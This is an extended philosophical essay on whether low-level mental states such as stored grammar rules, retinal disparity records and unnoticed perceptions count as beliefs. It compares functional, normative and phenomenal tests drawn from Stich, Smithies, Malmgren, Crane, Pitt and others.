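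Schwitzgebel's main argument for ignoring architecture is that we care about what people believe because we care about what they will do, feel and infer. If a creature had all our dispositions but a very different internal structure, we would want a word for what it had in common with us, and "belief" would serve. This is a good argument against requiring every believer to have a human architecture. It is less helpful for questions about one internal state of a human being, since that state might explain why her dispositions occur together or separately. For instance, a man who gradually loses the ability to recall a name may have lost the stored name or only some ways of retrieving it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest testing when he can recall the name and when he can only recognise it. Representational functionalism therefore seems better suited to deciding whether a low-level state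 is a belief. The dispositional account is still a useful check, because if a person has almost none of the dispositions that go with believing *p*, calling one of her inner states the belief that *p* explains little.

### Is every premise a belief?

Gilbert Harman, whose argument in *Thought* Stich set out to answer, relies on one part of the role of belief. People judge distance from cues such as which surfaces overlap and how their texture changes. Harman finds it natural to call this inference, since the cues make it reasonable to suppose that the objects are where the perceiver takes them to be. He replies to the objection that this stretches the word by saying that we already speak of computers as inferring, and that psychologists think of perceivers as information-processing devices too.

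Descartes could have agreed that perception involves inference, but in his tradition the premises are beliefs about how things look. Harman thinks the inference must start earlier, because cues about overlap and texture help to determine how things look. He finds no more basic layer of visual experience that could supply the premises, so he traces the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. He therefore sees some reason to say that perceivers believe the stimulation itself.

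Stich divides the argument into two claims. The first is that low-level states, all the way down to the retina, take part in inference, and the second is that only beliefs can do so. He largely accepts the first claim, but he doesn't think it matters whether the word "inference" sounds natural. We need to know whether the process that leads from the retina to a belief resembles the process that leads from old beliefs to new ones, and that is an empirical question. Stich thought that early models of perception and problem solving made the resemblance plausible. (Some philosophers would add further conditions, such as Boghossian's requirement that the reasoner take her premises to support her conclusion.)

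Together the two claims imply that low-level states are beliefs, so Stich gives up the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. Ordinary reasoning gives him some support, because people can reason from premises they don't believe. A woman planning an evening out may suppose that she has missed the last train and infer that she would need a taxi. Even if Harman restricted the principle to inferences that end in outright belief, as perception usually does, he would still be relying on a single part of the role of belief. A retinal state leads directly to few conclusions and serves few desires, which is some reason to think it isn't a belief.

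Stich denies that the dispute is merely about how to use the word "belief". If psychologists adopted Harman's usage, they might look for laws that held for everything they now called a belief. One candidate would be that people who believe *p*, and also believe that if *p* then *q*, tend to conclude that *q*. This would often hold for beliefs that people can report, but it would fail for stored rules of grammar, as Stich's example about Chomsky illustrates. The psychologists would have to restrict the law to a narrower class, roughly the states we called beliefs before. Stich suggests that this class corresponds to a real division in the mind, with accessible beliefs forming one integrated subsystem and subdoxastic states belonging to various specialised subsystems that have little contact with it and perhaps none with one another. This is an empirical hypothesis, and if it were false, Harman's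 wider usage would do much less harm.

Harman also has trouble saying what the perceiver believes when light stimulates her retina. He grants that she usually has no beliefs about her retinas, but he holds that the stimulations are themselves the beliefs and that it may be impossible to put their content into words. Stich replies that any sentence we tried would sound wrong because the perceiver could neither report its content nor reason freely from it. If we stop calling the state a belief, we can describe its content in ordinary words without implying that she believes it, so we no longer need inexpressible contents. The reply is weaker as an argument that the states aren't beliefs, because it depends on our reluctance to attribute such beliefs, which Harman could dismiss as a habit of everyday speech.

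### Nassau Street and fragmented belief

Ordinary beliefs aren't perfectly integrated either. David Lewis, for example, held three beliefs about Nassau Street and the nearby railway, any two of which entail that the third is false. Drayson quotes his explanation from *Logic for equivocators* (1982): "Different fragments came into action in different situations".

Stich's requirement is compatible with this case because it concerns *potential* inferences. Lewis could have brought his beliefs together if someone had asked him to draw a map. Even before that, each belief could combine with many others. For example, he could have used his belief about the street and a belief about where the sun rises to work out which drivers would face the morning sun. Asking a speaker to think about her grammar doesn't enable her to use a stored rule in this way. The Nassau Street case shows that a belief can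 go unused when it is relevant, but not that it can lack the capacity to combine widely.

Someone who thinks that stored rules are beliefs could appeal to fragmentation. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that people literally store their beliefs in separate fragments, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini point out that a person may then have several copies of the same belief. A linguist who has learned rule *r* from a paper might have one copy connected to her theories and another confined to her language mechanism. Stich's contrast between the stored rule and the belief would then only be a contrast between a badly connected copy and a well-connected one. But Lewis's fragments belonged to one system of belief partly because a question could bring their contents together. If nothing the linguist learns, wants or hears could bring the confined copy into contact with her other beliefs, calling it a belief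 in another fragment is only another way of saying that it is isolated.

Other philosophers hold that different beliefs guide a person in different contexts or for different purposes, so they can explain fragmentation without positing separate stores. Drayson shows how this could extend to perception. To explain an optical illusion, we might say that a viewer implicitly believes light is coming from above while she says it is coming from below. We could avoid attributing a contradiction to her by saying that she believes the first for the purpose of guiding vision and the second for more general purposes. But this makes the test too easy to pass, as Marley-Payne's proposal to relativise belief to tasks did. If one purpose is enough, the viewer of a stereogram also believes, for the purpose of seeing depth, that a dot is displaced on her retina.

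Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object instead that talk of purposes merely restates what people do, whereas separate stores would explain it. That explanation works only if the stores exist where the theory says they do, and Drayson cites Norby's argument that the divisions empirical psychologists draw cut across some of those fragmentation theorists propose.

Integration seems to be a matter of degree. Thompson reads Stich this way and ranks mental states accordingly, from considered judgments at the top, through explicit and then implicit beliefs, to subdoxastic states at the bottom. This reading fits Stich's claim that subdoxastic states have few inferential connections with beliefs, rather than none. Psychologists could still draw a real boundary if most states had either very many potential connections or very few, because the boundary would fall in the gap between the two groups. If states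 were spread evenly, any threshold would be arbitrary, and it might be better to follow Schwitzgebel and describe the mixture. Stich and Thompson argue from selected examples, so their arguments can't establish how the states are distributed.

### The three examples, part by part

The stored rule of grammar responds only partly to evidence. Speakers build up their grammar gradually as they learn to talk, so what they hear presumably shapes it. But an adult who read a convincing paper against rule *r* would probably go on speaking as before. As the Chomsky example showed, the rule also combines with few of a speaker's beliefs. A linguist who thinks that no rule has a certain feature may change her mind when she comes to believe in a rule that has it, but not merely because she stores that rule. The rule helps a speaker say whatever she wants, but she couldn't use it directly to win a bet about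 syntax. She would have to work it out from her own judgments about sentences, and would then have a new belief. A representational functionalist should therefore deny that the stored rule is a belief, unless psychologists find that the laws of belief hold for such states.

The record of disparity fails the test more clearly. It is highly sensitive to the images on the two retinas and, as far as we know, to no other evidence. It leads only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene, and it combines with her desires only through those beliefs. If she wants to point to the nearer region, she can. If a researcher offered her money to say which way the dot was displaced, she would have to reason backwards from the apparent depth. The record is not a belief on Schwitzgebel's account either, because she has hardly any of the dispositions of someone who believes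 that a dot lies five seconds of arc closer to her nose.

If some state recorded pupil size in Hess's experiment, it would depend on what the man saw, and telling him that the pupils were the same size probably wouldn't change it. Stich imagines a man in this position who believes that the earlobes in one photograph are enlarged. If he also believed that the pupils were enlarged, he might conclude that several features were, but the unnoticed record doesn't lead him to that conclusion. The record might affect which woman he wanted to meet, by making her seem more attractive, but he couldn't use it to sort photographs by pupil size.

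The two theories differ most on this example, because some of the men might notice the pupils if asked. For Stich, the question gives them a new belief, and the earlier state still isn't one. A representationalist can agree, since she can distinguish the two states. On Schwitzgebel's account, belief depends only on what a person is disposed to do, feel and conclude, and those dispositions include answering correctly when prompted. On this account, a man who would notice, if asked, that the pupils are larger is somewhat closer to believing it than a speaker is to believing a rule of her grammar.

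## The normative test: does the state answer to standards of rationality?

David Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway couldn't all be true. When he noticed this, he ought to have given up at least one, and if he had kept all three we could fairly have called him irrational. By contrast, a linguist who denies that English has rule *r* isn't contradicting herself, even though her language system stores *r* and uses it whenever someone speaks to her. She may be wrong about English, but Smithies (2019), in a summary of his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, finds nothing rationally defective about a person in her position. The normative test relies on this difference. A state passes if standards of rationality apply to it, even if it falls well short of them.

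Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, divides these standards into three, matching the three parts of belief's functional role. People should believe that things are as they appear unless they have reason to doubt it, they should act in ways that would satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true, and their beliefs should cohere. Philosophers disagree about whether coherence requires logical consistency or only degrees of confidence that obey the laws of probability. The two tests can still give different results. Suppose a woman believes that it is raining and wants her washing dry, but leaves it on the line for no reason. A functionalist has to count her inaction as some evidence that she doesn't believe it is raining. On the normative test, her inaction is no such evidence, because we criticise her for failing to act on something she believes.

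### Correctness, coherence and answerability

Philosophers who say that norms govern belief may mean that a belief is correct only if it is true, that a person's beliefs ought to cohere, or that she is answerable for what she believes. A low-level state might meet one of these conditions but not the others.

Many states can be correct or incorrect, including some that are plainly not beliefs. If the visual system records a displacement of five seconds of arc when the real displacement is eight, the record is inaccurate, but so is a fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty. Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, uses animals to show that a state can be mistaken without answering to standards of rationality. We can say that a bird mistakenly believed a poisonous berry was edible, but it sounds wrong to say that the bird ought not to have believed it. We would say this of a spy who believes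 that a tapped phone line is secure.

Some low-level states may also have to cohere with one another. A language system would work badly if it stored two rules that gave opposite results for the same sentence. But beliefs have to cohere across all subjects. The linguist's beliefs about syntax have to fit her beliefs about Chomsky, her own data and everything else, whereas nobody thinks that her stored rules ought to fit her theories. Malmgren (2023), in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, points out that coherence also differs from justification. For example, a conspiracy theorist's beliefs may fit together perfectly without any evidence to support them.

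A person is answerable for a belief when we can reasonably ask why she holds it and think less of her if her reasons are bad. This fits with what Hieronymi calls evaluative control, since someone who finds that her reasons are bad can change her mind. We can ask the linguist why she denies that English has rule *r*, but it would be pointless to ask why she stores *r*, and she couldn't get rid of it by deciding that she had no good reason to store it. Low-level states seem further from meeting this condition than the other two.

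### Davidson's requirement

The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a person must be largely rational to have beliefs. We work out what people believe from what they say and do, which requires assuming that most of their beliefs fit together and fit their actions. If a man told us that it was pouring, hung out his washing and complained about the drought, we would begin to doubt that he meant what we mean by "pouring". In a passage that Drayson quotes, Davidson writes that anyone who attributes attitudes is committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in the pattern of behaviour, belief and desire. He also thought that no behaviour could justify attributing an obviously contradictory belief to someone.

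This gives us a reason not to say that the linguist believes *r*, since she sincerely and repeatedly denies it, but the reason isn't decisive. Believing that *p* and separately believing that not-*p* is a lesser failing than believing the contradiction "*p* and not-*p*", and Lewis's beliefs conflicted for a while without anyone doubting that he had them. Davidson's requirement also concerns the whole pattern. A person who is rational on the whole could have a few beliefs that don't fit, so the requirement can't settle the status of a single state.

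Low-level states can have content even if they fail this test. Drayson explains that a subpersonal theory can identify an inner state by its physical or computational properties and then assign it a content, without assuming that the state fits into a rational pattern. The theory is meant to explain how a mechanism works and doesn't have to show that anyone's reasons are good.

Smithies doubts that beliefs have to be even roughly rational, because psychologists have found so much bad reasoning and because people with delusions seem to believe them. *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (Smithies 2012) proposes a weaker requirement, that beliefs must be open to rational assessment. A delusion meets this requirement because we can call it irrational. A stored rule that a language system uses to work out the structure of a sentence doesn't meet it, because it makes no sense to ask whether the system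 is being reasonable. The weaker requirement is more useful for sorting low-level states because it separates states that violate rational standards from states to which those standards don't apply.

### Smithies's argument for conscious access

Smithies uses the difference between beliefs and subdoxastic states to argue for a theory of belief:

1. Norms of rationality apply to beliefs and don't apply to subdoxastic states.
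2. This isn't a brute fact. Some difference between the states that isn't itself normative must explain it.
3. The main candidates are that beliefs are inferentially integrated and that their contents are accessible to consciousness.
4. In cases where a state has only one of these features, the norms apply if the state is accessible and don't apply if it is merely integrated.
5. Conscious access therefore explains why the norms apply to beliefs.

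By access he means that someone who believes *p* would consciously judge that *p* if she considered the question. (He thinks the judgment has to be phenomenally conscious, which needs an argument of its own.)

The fourth step depends on two variations of Stich's Chomsky example. In both, a woman's mind contains a representation of *r*, and she believes that if *r*, then Chomsky is seriously mistaken.

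In one variation, the representation is accessible but isolated. The person judges that *r* is true when asked, but has no tendency to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies finds this irrational. The person accepts that if *r* is true, Chomsky is mistaken, and she would accept *r*, so she is committed to the conclusion. He argues that if the representation gives rise to that commitment, it must be a belief, so access is enough for belief.

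In the other variation the representation is integrated but inaccessible. She does tend to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but if she considered whether *r* is true, she wouldn't judge that it is. Smithies finds this irrational too, because someone who doesn't accept the first half of a conditional shouldn't use it to infer the second half. The representation doesn't commit her to anything, so it is subdoxastic even though it is integrated. Access is therefore also necessary for belief.

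### The isolated rule, described differently

Malmgren objects that the cases leave out details on which our verdicts may depend. We aren't told why the woman with the isolated rule fails to draw the conclusion. Perhaps something like a brain injury is interfering with a connection that would normally work. In that case her failure still looks irrational, although the injury may excuse it. But perhaps her representation of the rule has no connection to her other beliefs because human minds are built that way, as they seem to be with ordinary grammatical rules. Malmgren then finds the verdict much less clear, since she doubts that rationality requires us to do things we couldn't do without substantially rebuilding our minds.

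The same distinction applies to Smithies's real-life example of an isolated belief. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse, yet this belief may have surprisingly little effect on their other beliefs. Malmgren replies that such delusions very plausibly come from impaired functioning. The belief may still be of a kind that integrates with other beliefs, just as a sprained ankle is still the kind of thing people walk on.

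Smithies has since described a purer case. Karl feels convinced that his wife is an impostor, but the conviction doesn't make him anxious or lead him to call the police, and Smithies stipulates that it does nothing else that beliefs normally do. Smithies argues that Karl is irrational both because he lacks evidence and because he is unmoved by what he is convinced of, and that only a belief could make him irrational in these ways. Something does seem wrong with Karl, but we probably imagine him as an ordinary man in whom something has broken down, which is the kind of interference Malmgren describes. Smithies also wants to allow for a solitary Martian whose convictions have never had any of the usual effects and weren't built to have them. "I should know better" criticism hardly applies to the Martian, because no amount of thinking could bring its convictions into line with its evidence or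 actions.

Another description of the isolated rule removes the support for Smithies more directly. Asking the woman about *r* may cause her to form a new belief, as Stich thought it might with the men who hadn't noticed the pupils. If she then accepted *r* but refused to draw the conclusion, the new belief would explain why she was irrational, and the stored rule could remain subdoxastic. Smithies can rule this out by stipulating that her judgment expresses the stored representation and doesn't merely coincide with it. That makes the case coherent, but in practice we would need a way to tell whether her judgment expressed the stored representation or a new belief.

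### The inaccessible rule, described differently

The details matter just as much when the rule is integrated but inaccessible. Suppose the woman learned *r* from good evidence, new evidence would change the representation, and she would judge that *r* if she weren't repressing it. Most of us would then be willing to say that she believes *r*, and Smithies could agree, because he accepts that repression can mask a disposition to judge. The intuition that she has no right to her conclusion is strongest when we imagine that the representation by its nature cannot become conscious and that the conclusion comes to her from nowhere.

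Even then, calling her irrational can support the opposite verdict. Her fault may be that she relies on *r* in her reasoning but won't accept it when asked. On this description, the representation is a belief she fails to acknowledge, and her fault is a conflict between her attitudes. Smithies needs a reason to prefer his own diagnosis, that the inference lacks a premise, and the intuition that something is wrong with her doesn't provide one.

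Smithies also argues that if an inaccessible state could justify beliefs about the world without justifying any belief about itself, a person might have justification to believe something like "*p*, but I have no justification to believe that *p*". He thinks nobody could ever have justification to believe that. Malmgren is open to a position between Smithies's and Stich's, on which some inaccessible but well-integrated states can help to justify beliefs even though they can't themselves be justified or unjustified. On this view, the woman's representation of *r* could support her conclusion without being a belief.

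Raleigh, in *Comments on Smithies*, raises a related objection about zombies, imagined creatures that are physically and functionally like us but have no conscious experience. Smithies grants that zombies would have mental representations, because psychology can't explain behaviour without them, but he denies that norms of rationality would apply to them. Raleigh replies that we couldn't make sense of zombie scientists without saying that some used their evidence better than others. If Smithies answers that this would be rationality in name only, then by the same reasoning zombies would have representations in name only. This is a good objection to Smithies's explanation of the norms, but it does little to show that they apply to a stored rule. A zombie linguist could also deny a rule that her language system used, and we would have no more reason to call her inconsistent than we would a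 conscious linguist.

### A missing candidate

Malmgren also argues that even if the two cases are conceivable, they show at most that access and integration are different concepts. Someone who thinks that belief requires both may be making a claim about the nature of belief that doesn't follow from the concept alone, and conceivable cases don't refute such a claim. She adds that integration is a fact about which states cause which, whereas coherence is a standard that a set of states may or may not meet. Isolated states could happen to be consistent, and a state could be widely integrated without any requirement of coherence applying to it.

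Her own explanation of the norms combines access with a kind of control. We can assess a state for rationality if its owner can become aware of it and can revise it directly by deliberating. Smithies's cases don't mention control, but we may be assuming it when we read them. We naturally imagine that the woman who judges *r* to be true could reconsider and change her mind. If we add that she goes on judging *r* to be true after deciding that the evidence is against it, her judgement seems compulsive, and it is less obvious that we should criticise her for not reasoning from *r*.

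Mărășoiu (2016), in *Rationality, Consciousness and Cognition*, reaches a similar position by a different argument. In 2012 Smithies supported his theory by linking rationality to critical reflection. On his view, a belief is rational, roughly, if it would survive ideal scrutiny, and people can only scrutinise what they can find by introspection. Mărășoiu objects that people seldom form beliefs by reflecting on them, and that we could judge rationality by whether their reasoning follows good patterns. He prefers to start from responsibility and, drawing on Hieronymi's idea of control, counts a state as a person's own if she is responsible for it. He still concludes that people must be able to introspect their beliefs, but this needs more argument than he gives. Someone could be responsible for an opinion because it came from her own careless thinking, yet be unable to find it by introspection.

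### Are norms essential to belief?

So far the norms have served as evidence of which states are beliefs. Some philosophers, whom Schnurr calls doxastic normativists, say that norms are also part of what makes a state a belief, as the rules of tennis are part of what makes a stroke a serve. If they are right, a state can't be a belief unless the norms of belief apply to it.

Schnurr argues that the obligation to avoid false beliefs does not come from the nature of belief. If it did, it would apply to any creature that has beliefs, but animals and small children seem to have beliefs and we don't hold them to it. A normativist could reply that animals have only "proto-beliefs", such as the state that makes a dog run when it hears its food box rattle. Schnurr answers that evolution removes biological structures slowly, so humans would probably have kept proto-beliefs alongside their beliefs,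 but introspection gives no sign of them. This appeal to introspection is weak, since introspection gives no sign of stored grammar either.

She then supposes that humans do have proto-beliefs. In her example, Jack has poisoned his children with foxglove berries, and a brain scan shows that he had no belief that the berries were edible, but did have a proto-belief that they were. Schnurr thinks we would still say he was wrong to have the proto-belief. If so, a state can be answerable to standards of rationality even if its owner didn't know about it. But we may be blaming Jack for feeding his children berries he hadn't checked, in which case the proto-belief explains his action but isn't a further fault.

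Another difficulty for normativism is that defining belief in terms of rational dispositions may exclude the most irrational beliefs. The philosopher Ruth Millikan avoids this by classifying beliefs by what they are supposed to do, as biologists classify organs. On her view, a false belief is still a belief, just as a diseased heart is still a heart. Schnurr rejects this kind of theory too, but someone who thinks that low-level states are beliefs could use it to argue that a state need only answer to its own subsystem's standard of accuracy. For example, a visual subsystem has the function of measuring disparity, so its records can succeed or fail by that standard.

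Smithies accepts that such standards exist but says that they aren't standards of rationality. In 2012 he left this distinction largely to intuition, though he said he had argued elsewhere that rational norms depend on accessibility in a way that computational norms need not. This could make his argument circular. If norms count as rational partly because they concern accessible states, then they apply only to accessible states by definition. Answerability to reasons is a better way to distinguish the two kinds of standard. When a subsystem gets something wrong, we look for a fault and perhaps repair it, but when a person gets something wrong, we can also give her reasons, and she can change her mind because of them.

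We can use the test without accepting normativism. Schnurr thinks that strong norms apply to human beliefs but aren't part of what belief is, and Smithies thinks that something more basic explains those norms. But if animals have beliefs that they aren't answerable for, a lack of answerability can't by itself show that a state isn't a belief. It is stronger evidence in an adult human who is answerable for her other beliefs, because we then need to explain why this state is an exception, and one good explanation is that it isn't a belief.

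### Verdicts on the three examples

The stored rule of grammar fails the test. Even the standard of correctness applies to it awkwardly, because the rules a speaker stores help determine what her dialect is. Adults may correct a child who says "goed", since his rule differs from theirs, but nobody thinks he is being irrational. The linguist's denial of *r* doesn't make her incoherent either. If a colleague shows her good evidence that she stores *r*, she ought to believe that she does, but that requirement applies to her beliefs about her language system, not to the rule.

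The record of disparity has a clear standard of accuracy. But suppose a researcher tells the viewer that the two images are identical, and she believes him while her visual system still records a displacement. She has no inconsistency to resolve. If the record is wrong, the fault is in her eyes or visual system, and it would be absurd to ask her to justify it.

A state that recorded pupil size could be accurate or inaccurate in the same way, but a man in that state wouldn't be irrational for believing that the pupils were equal. We might criticise a decision the state led to, such as trusting one woman more than the other for no reason he could give. If he notices the pupils when asked, he becomes answerable for what he then says about them. For Smithies, the earlier state was a belief only if the man's answer expresses it, so it wasn't a belief if Stich is right that the question produces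 a new one. It would also fail Malmgren's condition, since the man probably couldn't revise it by deliberating.

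## The phenomenal test: must a belief be able to reach consciousness?

Smithies defines belief by the conscious judgments it is disposed to produce, so he asks whether a man's answer about the pupils expresses his earlier state. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, find a similar, earlier idea in David Hume, who thought that belief differs from imagination in being "something felt by the mind". They contrast him with the nineteenth-century philosopher Alexander Bain, who cared less about how people feel than about what they are ready to do. On Bain's view, people show that they believe a gold sovereign is worth twenty shillings by being willing to swap one for the other.

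The phenomenal test follows Hume, as the functional test follows Bain, but Hume's followers disagree about how much consciousness a belief needs. Pitt (2016), in *Conscious Belief*, holds that a belief must itself be conscious, so strictly speaking nobody believes anything in dreamless sleep. Smithies requires only that the believer be disposed to feel convinced when she considers the matter. A weaker requirement is access consciousness, which means that the content must be available for report and reasoning, with no feeling required.

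### Can a belief be conscious at all?

In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane argues that no belief is conscious. Beliefs store information for later use, so they have to persist when people think about something else or fall asleep. Conscious thoughts are events that end when the person stops thinking them. Crane concludes that an "occurrent belief" can't be a belief, any more than a breaking can be an instance of fragility. On his view, what we call a conscious belief is a conscious thought with the same content as the belief. He points out that nobody talks of "occurrent knowledge", although people bring what they know to mind all the time.

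Pitt denies that sleepers literally believe things. When we say that a sleeping woman sings well, we mean that her singing is good when she sings. Similarly, she is disposed to believe various things but doesn't believe them while she sleeps. He compares her brain to a hard drive, which contains no photographs, only what the computer needs to produce them. He also questions whether a belief has to last, since someone who accepts a thought, acts on it and immediately forgets it seems to have believed it for a moment.

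In his reply in *Aspects of Psychologism*, Crane (2016) compares coming to believe something with getting married, which is an event and not the same thing as being married. He also objects that Pitt leaves out action, since the disposition that produces conscious thoughts also controls what people do. This second objection seems better. A woman absorbed in a phone call can walk to the station without thinking about where it is. Her belief about its location guides her all the way, whereas her ability to sing doesn't guide her actions in this way while she is silent.

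Crane admits that the dispute can look terminological, because he and Pitt agree that both the conscious event and the persisting state exist and disagree only about which to call "belief". Smithies once used the word only for the persisting state but now applies it to both, because he thinks the same norms of rationality govern them. He reasons that it is irrational to feel convinced of something against all one's evidence, even briefly. On this view, someone who thinks for a moment that it is Tuesday, when she knows that it is Wednesday, has a fleeting belief that conflicts with a persisting one.

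The dispute matters less for low-level states than it might seem. Pitt's requirement excludes stored rules of grammar, but it also excludes a woman's belief about her mother's maiden name whenever she isn't thinking about it. To separate the two, Pitt has to say that she is disposed to consciously affirm the name but not the rules. Smithies draws the line in the same place, and Crane can too, because he thinks a belief is accessible when its content can figure in a conscious thought.

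Crane (2017) has since questioned whether each belief we attribute corresponds to a separate state. He thinks a person's unconscious view of the world is often less determinate than our descriptions of it, which work as simplified models. If he is right, an ordinary judgment may not express any single state. Smithies's test would then be harder to apply, even to ordinary beliefs.

### Conviction

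Smithies illustrates conviction with the 2020 American presidential election. At first he doubted that Biden would win, then he grew more confident, and when the decisive results arrived he felt convinced. Each state felt different, though the proposition was the same. Conviction can also come without deliberation, as when it suddenly strikes someone that she has left her wallet at home. Smithies holds that the feeling of conviction doesn't reduce to bodily sensations, images or inner speech, and that it always has a content, because a person feels convinced *that* something is so.

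Some philosophers deny that thought has any phenomenal character of its own. Crane cites Michael Tye, who holds that the only phenomenal character in conscious thinking is that of the images and sensations that may accompany it. If Tye is right, a judgment could still involve phenomenal consciousness, for instance through a sentence in inner speech, but someone who doubts the sentence can also say it inwardly. Smithies therefore needs to claim both that judgments are conscious and that accepting a proposition feels different from merely entertaining it.

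### Searle's connection principle and phenomenal intentionality

According to John Searle's connection principle, an unconscious state is a mental state only if it could in principle become conscious. *Consciousness, Belief, and the Group Mind Hypothesis* (Overgaard and Salice, 2019) summarises his 1992 argument for this principle. The first premise is that mental states represent things under some aspects and not others. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. The second premise is that only consciousness can explain how a state represents its object under one aspect rather than another. A state that could never be conscious would therefore not represent anything under an aspect, so it wouldn't be a mental state with content.

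An opponent should reject the second premise. If Lois hears that Superman is on the roof, she won't worry about how he will get down, but if she hears that Clark Kent is there, she may fetch a ladder. Such differences in the effects of her states could explain the difference in aspect without appealing to consciousness. Searle could reply that causal patterns never determine exactly one aspect, but he would need to show that the content of visual or grammatical states has to be that precise. His conclusion is also stronger than the phenomenal test requires. If he is right, the record of disparity doesn't represent anything, so we couldn't even call it subdoxastic in Stich's sense.

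Pitt relies on a related thesis, phenomenal intentionality, which says that the phenomenal character of a conscious thought determines what the thought is about. Crane is sympathetic to this thesis, but Pitt argues that it conflicts with Crane's account of belief. On that account, standing beliefs are unconscious and have no phenomenal character, so they can't get their content from it, yet Crane wants them to share their contents with conscious thoughts. Pitt says that Crane must give up phenomenal intentionality, the shared contents or the claim that beliefs are unconscious, and he recommends giving up the last.

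Other defenders of phenomenal intentionality instead posit phenomenal qualities that exist unconsciously. They argue that people sometimes work things out while attending to something else, and that the beliefs involved must have their contents at the time, not just the potential to acquire them. If phenomenal qualities determine content, those qualities must be present even though the person isn't aware of them. An unfelt feeling sounds contradictory to many philosophers, but these defenders distinguish a quality from awareness of it. If they are right, a state could have phenomenal content and never be able to become conscious, so phenomenal intentionality alone wouldn't support the phenomenal test.

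### The argument from endorsement

Overgaard and Salice avoid claims about content in general. Their target is the view that groups such as companies can have beliefs without being conscious, but their argument applies to any state:

1. Anyone who believes that *p* endorses *p*, meaning that she takes *p* to be true.
2. Anyone who endorses *p* is disposed to judge consciously that *p*, provided that she is awake, considers the question and isn't confused or deceiving herself.
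3. Anyone who believes that *p* is therefore disposed to judge consciously that *p*.

They defend the second premise by rejecting other accounts of endorsement. Representing *p* as true isn't enough, because people do that when they assume *p* for the sake of argument. Being ready to draw conclusions from *p* isn't enough either, since someone exploring a hypothesis is also ready to do that. Behaving as if *p* were true is also insufficient. In William Alston's example, a military commander with no reliable information assumes that the enemy has taken a nearby hill and gives orders accordingly. He may act just as he would if he believed it, but he has no settled view.

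The second premise is still the one to reject, because Overgaard and Salice consider the alternatives one at a time. A functionalist would say that to endorse *p* is to have a state that plays the whole role of belief. The commander's assumption guides his orders, but he probably wouldn't rely on it in a private bet. He also adopted it because he had to act, and he could plan for a different possibility without any new evidence. These differences between assuming and believing don't depend on how anything feels.

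Overgaard and Salice also think it is close to incoherent to say that someone endorses *p* if *p* wouldn't seem true to her however carefully she thought about it. They compare this to citing activity in a pleasure centre of a woman's brain as evidence that she likes chili, although she isn't disposed to enjoy the taste. The comparison is persuasive for a state with few other effects, but less so for Ben's state, since he plans his errands as if the bridge were open, even though he judges, when asked, that it is closed. Marley-Payne rejects the idea that only states involved in speech and conscious thought are intelligent enough to be beliefs.

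They do allow beliefs that go against a person's better judgment. A visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon may believe it is safe and also take it to be unsafe. But if the bridge doesn't seem open to Ben in any way when he thinks about it, they have to deny that he believes it is open. Someone who gives more weight to what Ben does will see no reason to agree.

Repressed beliefs look like counterexamples, and Overgaard and Salice offer two ways of dealing with them. Repression may mask a disposition to judge, just as packing inside a fragile glass stops it from breaking when struck but leaves it fragile. Or repression may remove the disposition whenever the person starts to think about the subject, in which case, they say, the belief goes away for those moments. That disappearance is hard to accept if the supposed belief is what makes her change the subject, since it would vanish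 just when it was affecting what she does. Masking is the better account, provided there is independent evidence of a mask.

### The argument from abominable conjunctions

We can now examine the premises of Smithies's argument that inaccessible states can't justify beliefs. Someone has justification to believe a proposition if her evidence and other beliefs support it well enough, whether or not she goes on to believe it. Smithies argues roughly as follows:

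1. Beliefs can justify other beliefs about the world.
2. If a state could do this without also justifying its owner in believing that she was in it, she could have justification to believe something of the form "*p*, and I have no justification to believe that *p*".
3. Nobody can ever have justification to believe that.
4. A belief justifies its owner in believing that she has it only because its content is accessible to phenomenal consciousness.
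5. The contents of beliefs must therefore be accessible to phenomenal consciousness.

Suppose a representation of rule *r* justified a woman in believing that Chomsky was mistaken, although she could never become aware of the representation. She might have excellent reason to think that she had no support for this belief. She would then seem to have justification to believe what Smithies calls an abominable conjunction: "Chomsky is mistaken, and I have no justification to believe that he is".

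Someone who thinks access consciousness is enough for belief should reject the fourth premise. A woman who could report and reason about each of her beliefs could form well-supported opinions about what she believed, and the argument doesn't show that the reporting must feel like something.

People with blindsight can guess correctly about objects in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. A reader of Smithies's blog suggested that unconscious perception would give such a patient evidence once he had learned that his guesses were reliable. Smithies answered that the patient would instead be reasoning from his knowledge that he was inclined to guess "X" and that his guesses were usually right. That is a good reply about unconscious perception, but it leaves open whether the patient's knowledge of his own inclination requires anything more than access.

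Someone who thinks wholly inaccessible states can be beliefs has to reject an earlier premise, and the third is the most promising one to reject. A doctor might reason correctly from her patient's symptoms to a diagnosis, and a trustworthy colleague might then tell her, wrongly, that she has taken a drug that ruins her reasoning. Perhaps the symptoms still support the diagnosis while the colleague's testimony supports the claim that she has no justification for it. If so, abominable conjunctions can arise even when every relevant belief is accessible, so requiring access won't prevent them. Smithies would have to say that the testimony destroys her justification for the diagnosis, or that it can't justify her in thinking she has none.

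### Does access consciousness do all the work?

An opponent can accept that beliefs must be able to reach consciousness but deny that this has anything to do with feeling. Ned Block, who distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, describes a patient with reverse Anton's syndrome who considered himself blind but could read words in a small part of his visual field. He apparently just knew which word was there. If Block is right that the patient had no visual experience of the words, their content was access conscious without being phenomenally conscious.

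Overgaard and Salice reply that the patient was a conscious person, so the case doesn't show that a creature with no experience at all could have access consciousness. Block himself thinks it couldn't. The two also argue that access alone doesn't explain what happens when someone consciously brings a belief to mind. If Jack believes that penguins live at the South Pole, his brain can make this content available for reasoning and action without his thinking about penguins. Adding another available state that represents the belief would only give him one more thing ready for use. They conclude that the missing element is phenomenal consciousness, though they admit that they haven't ruled out every alternative.

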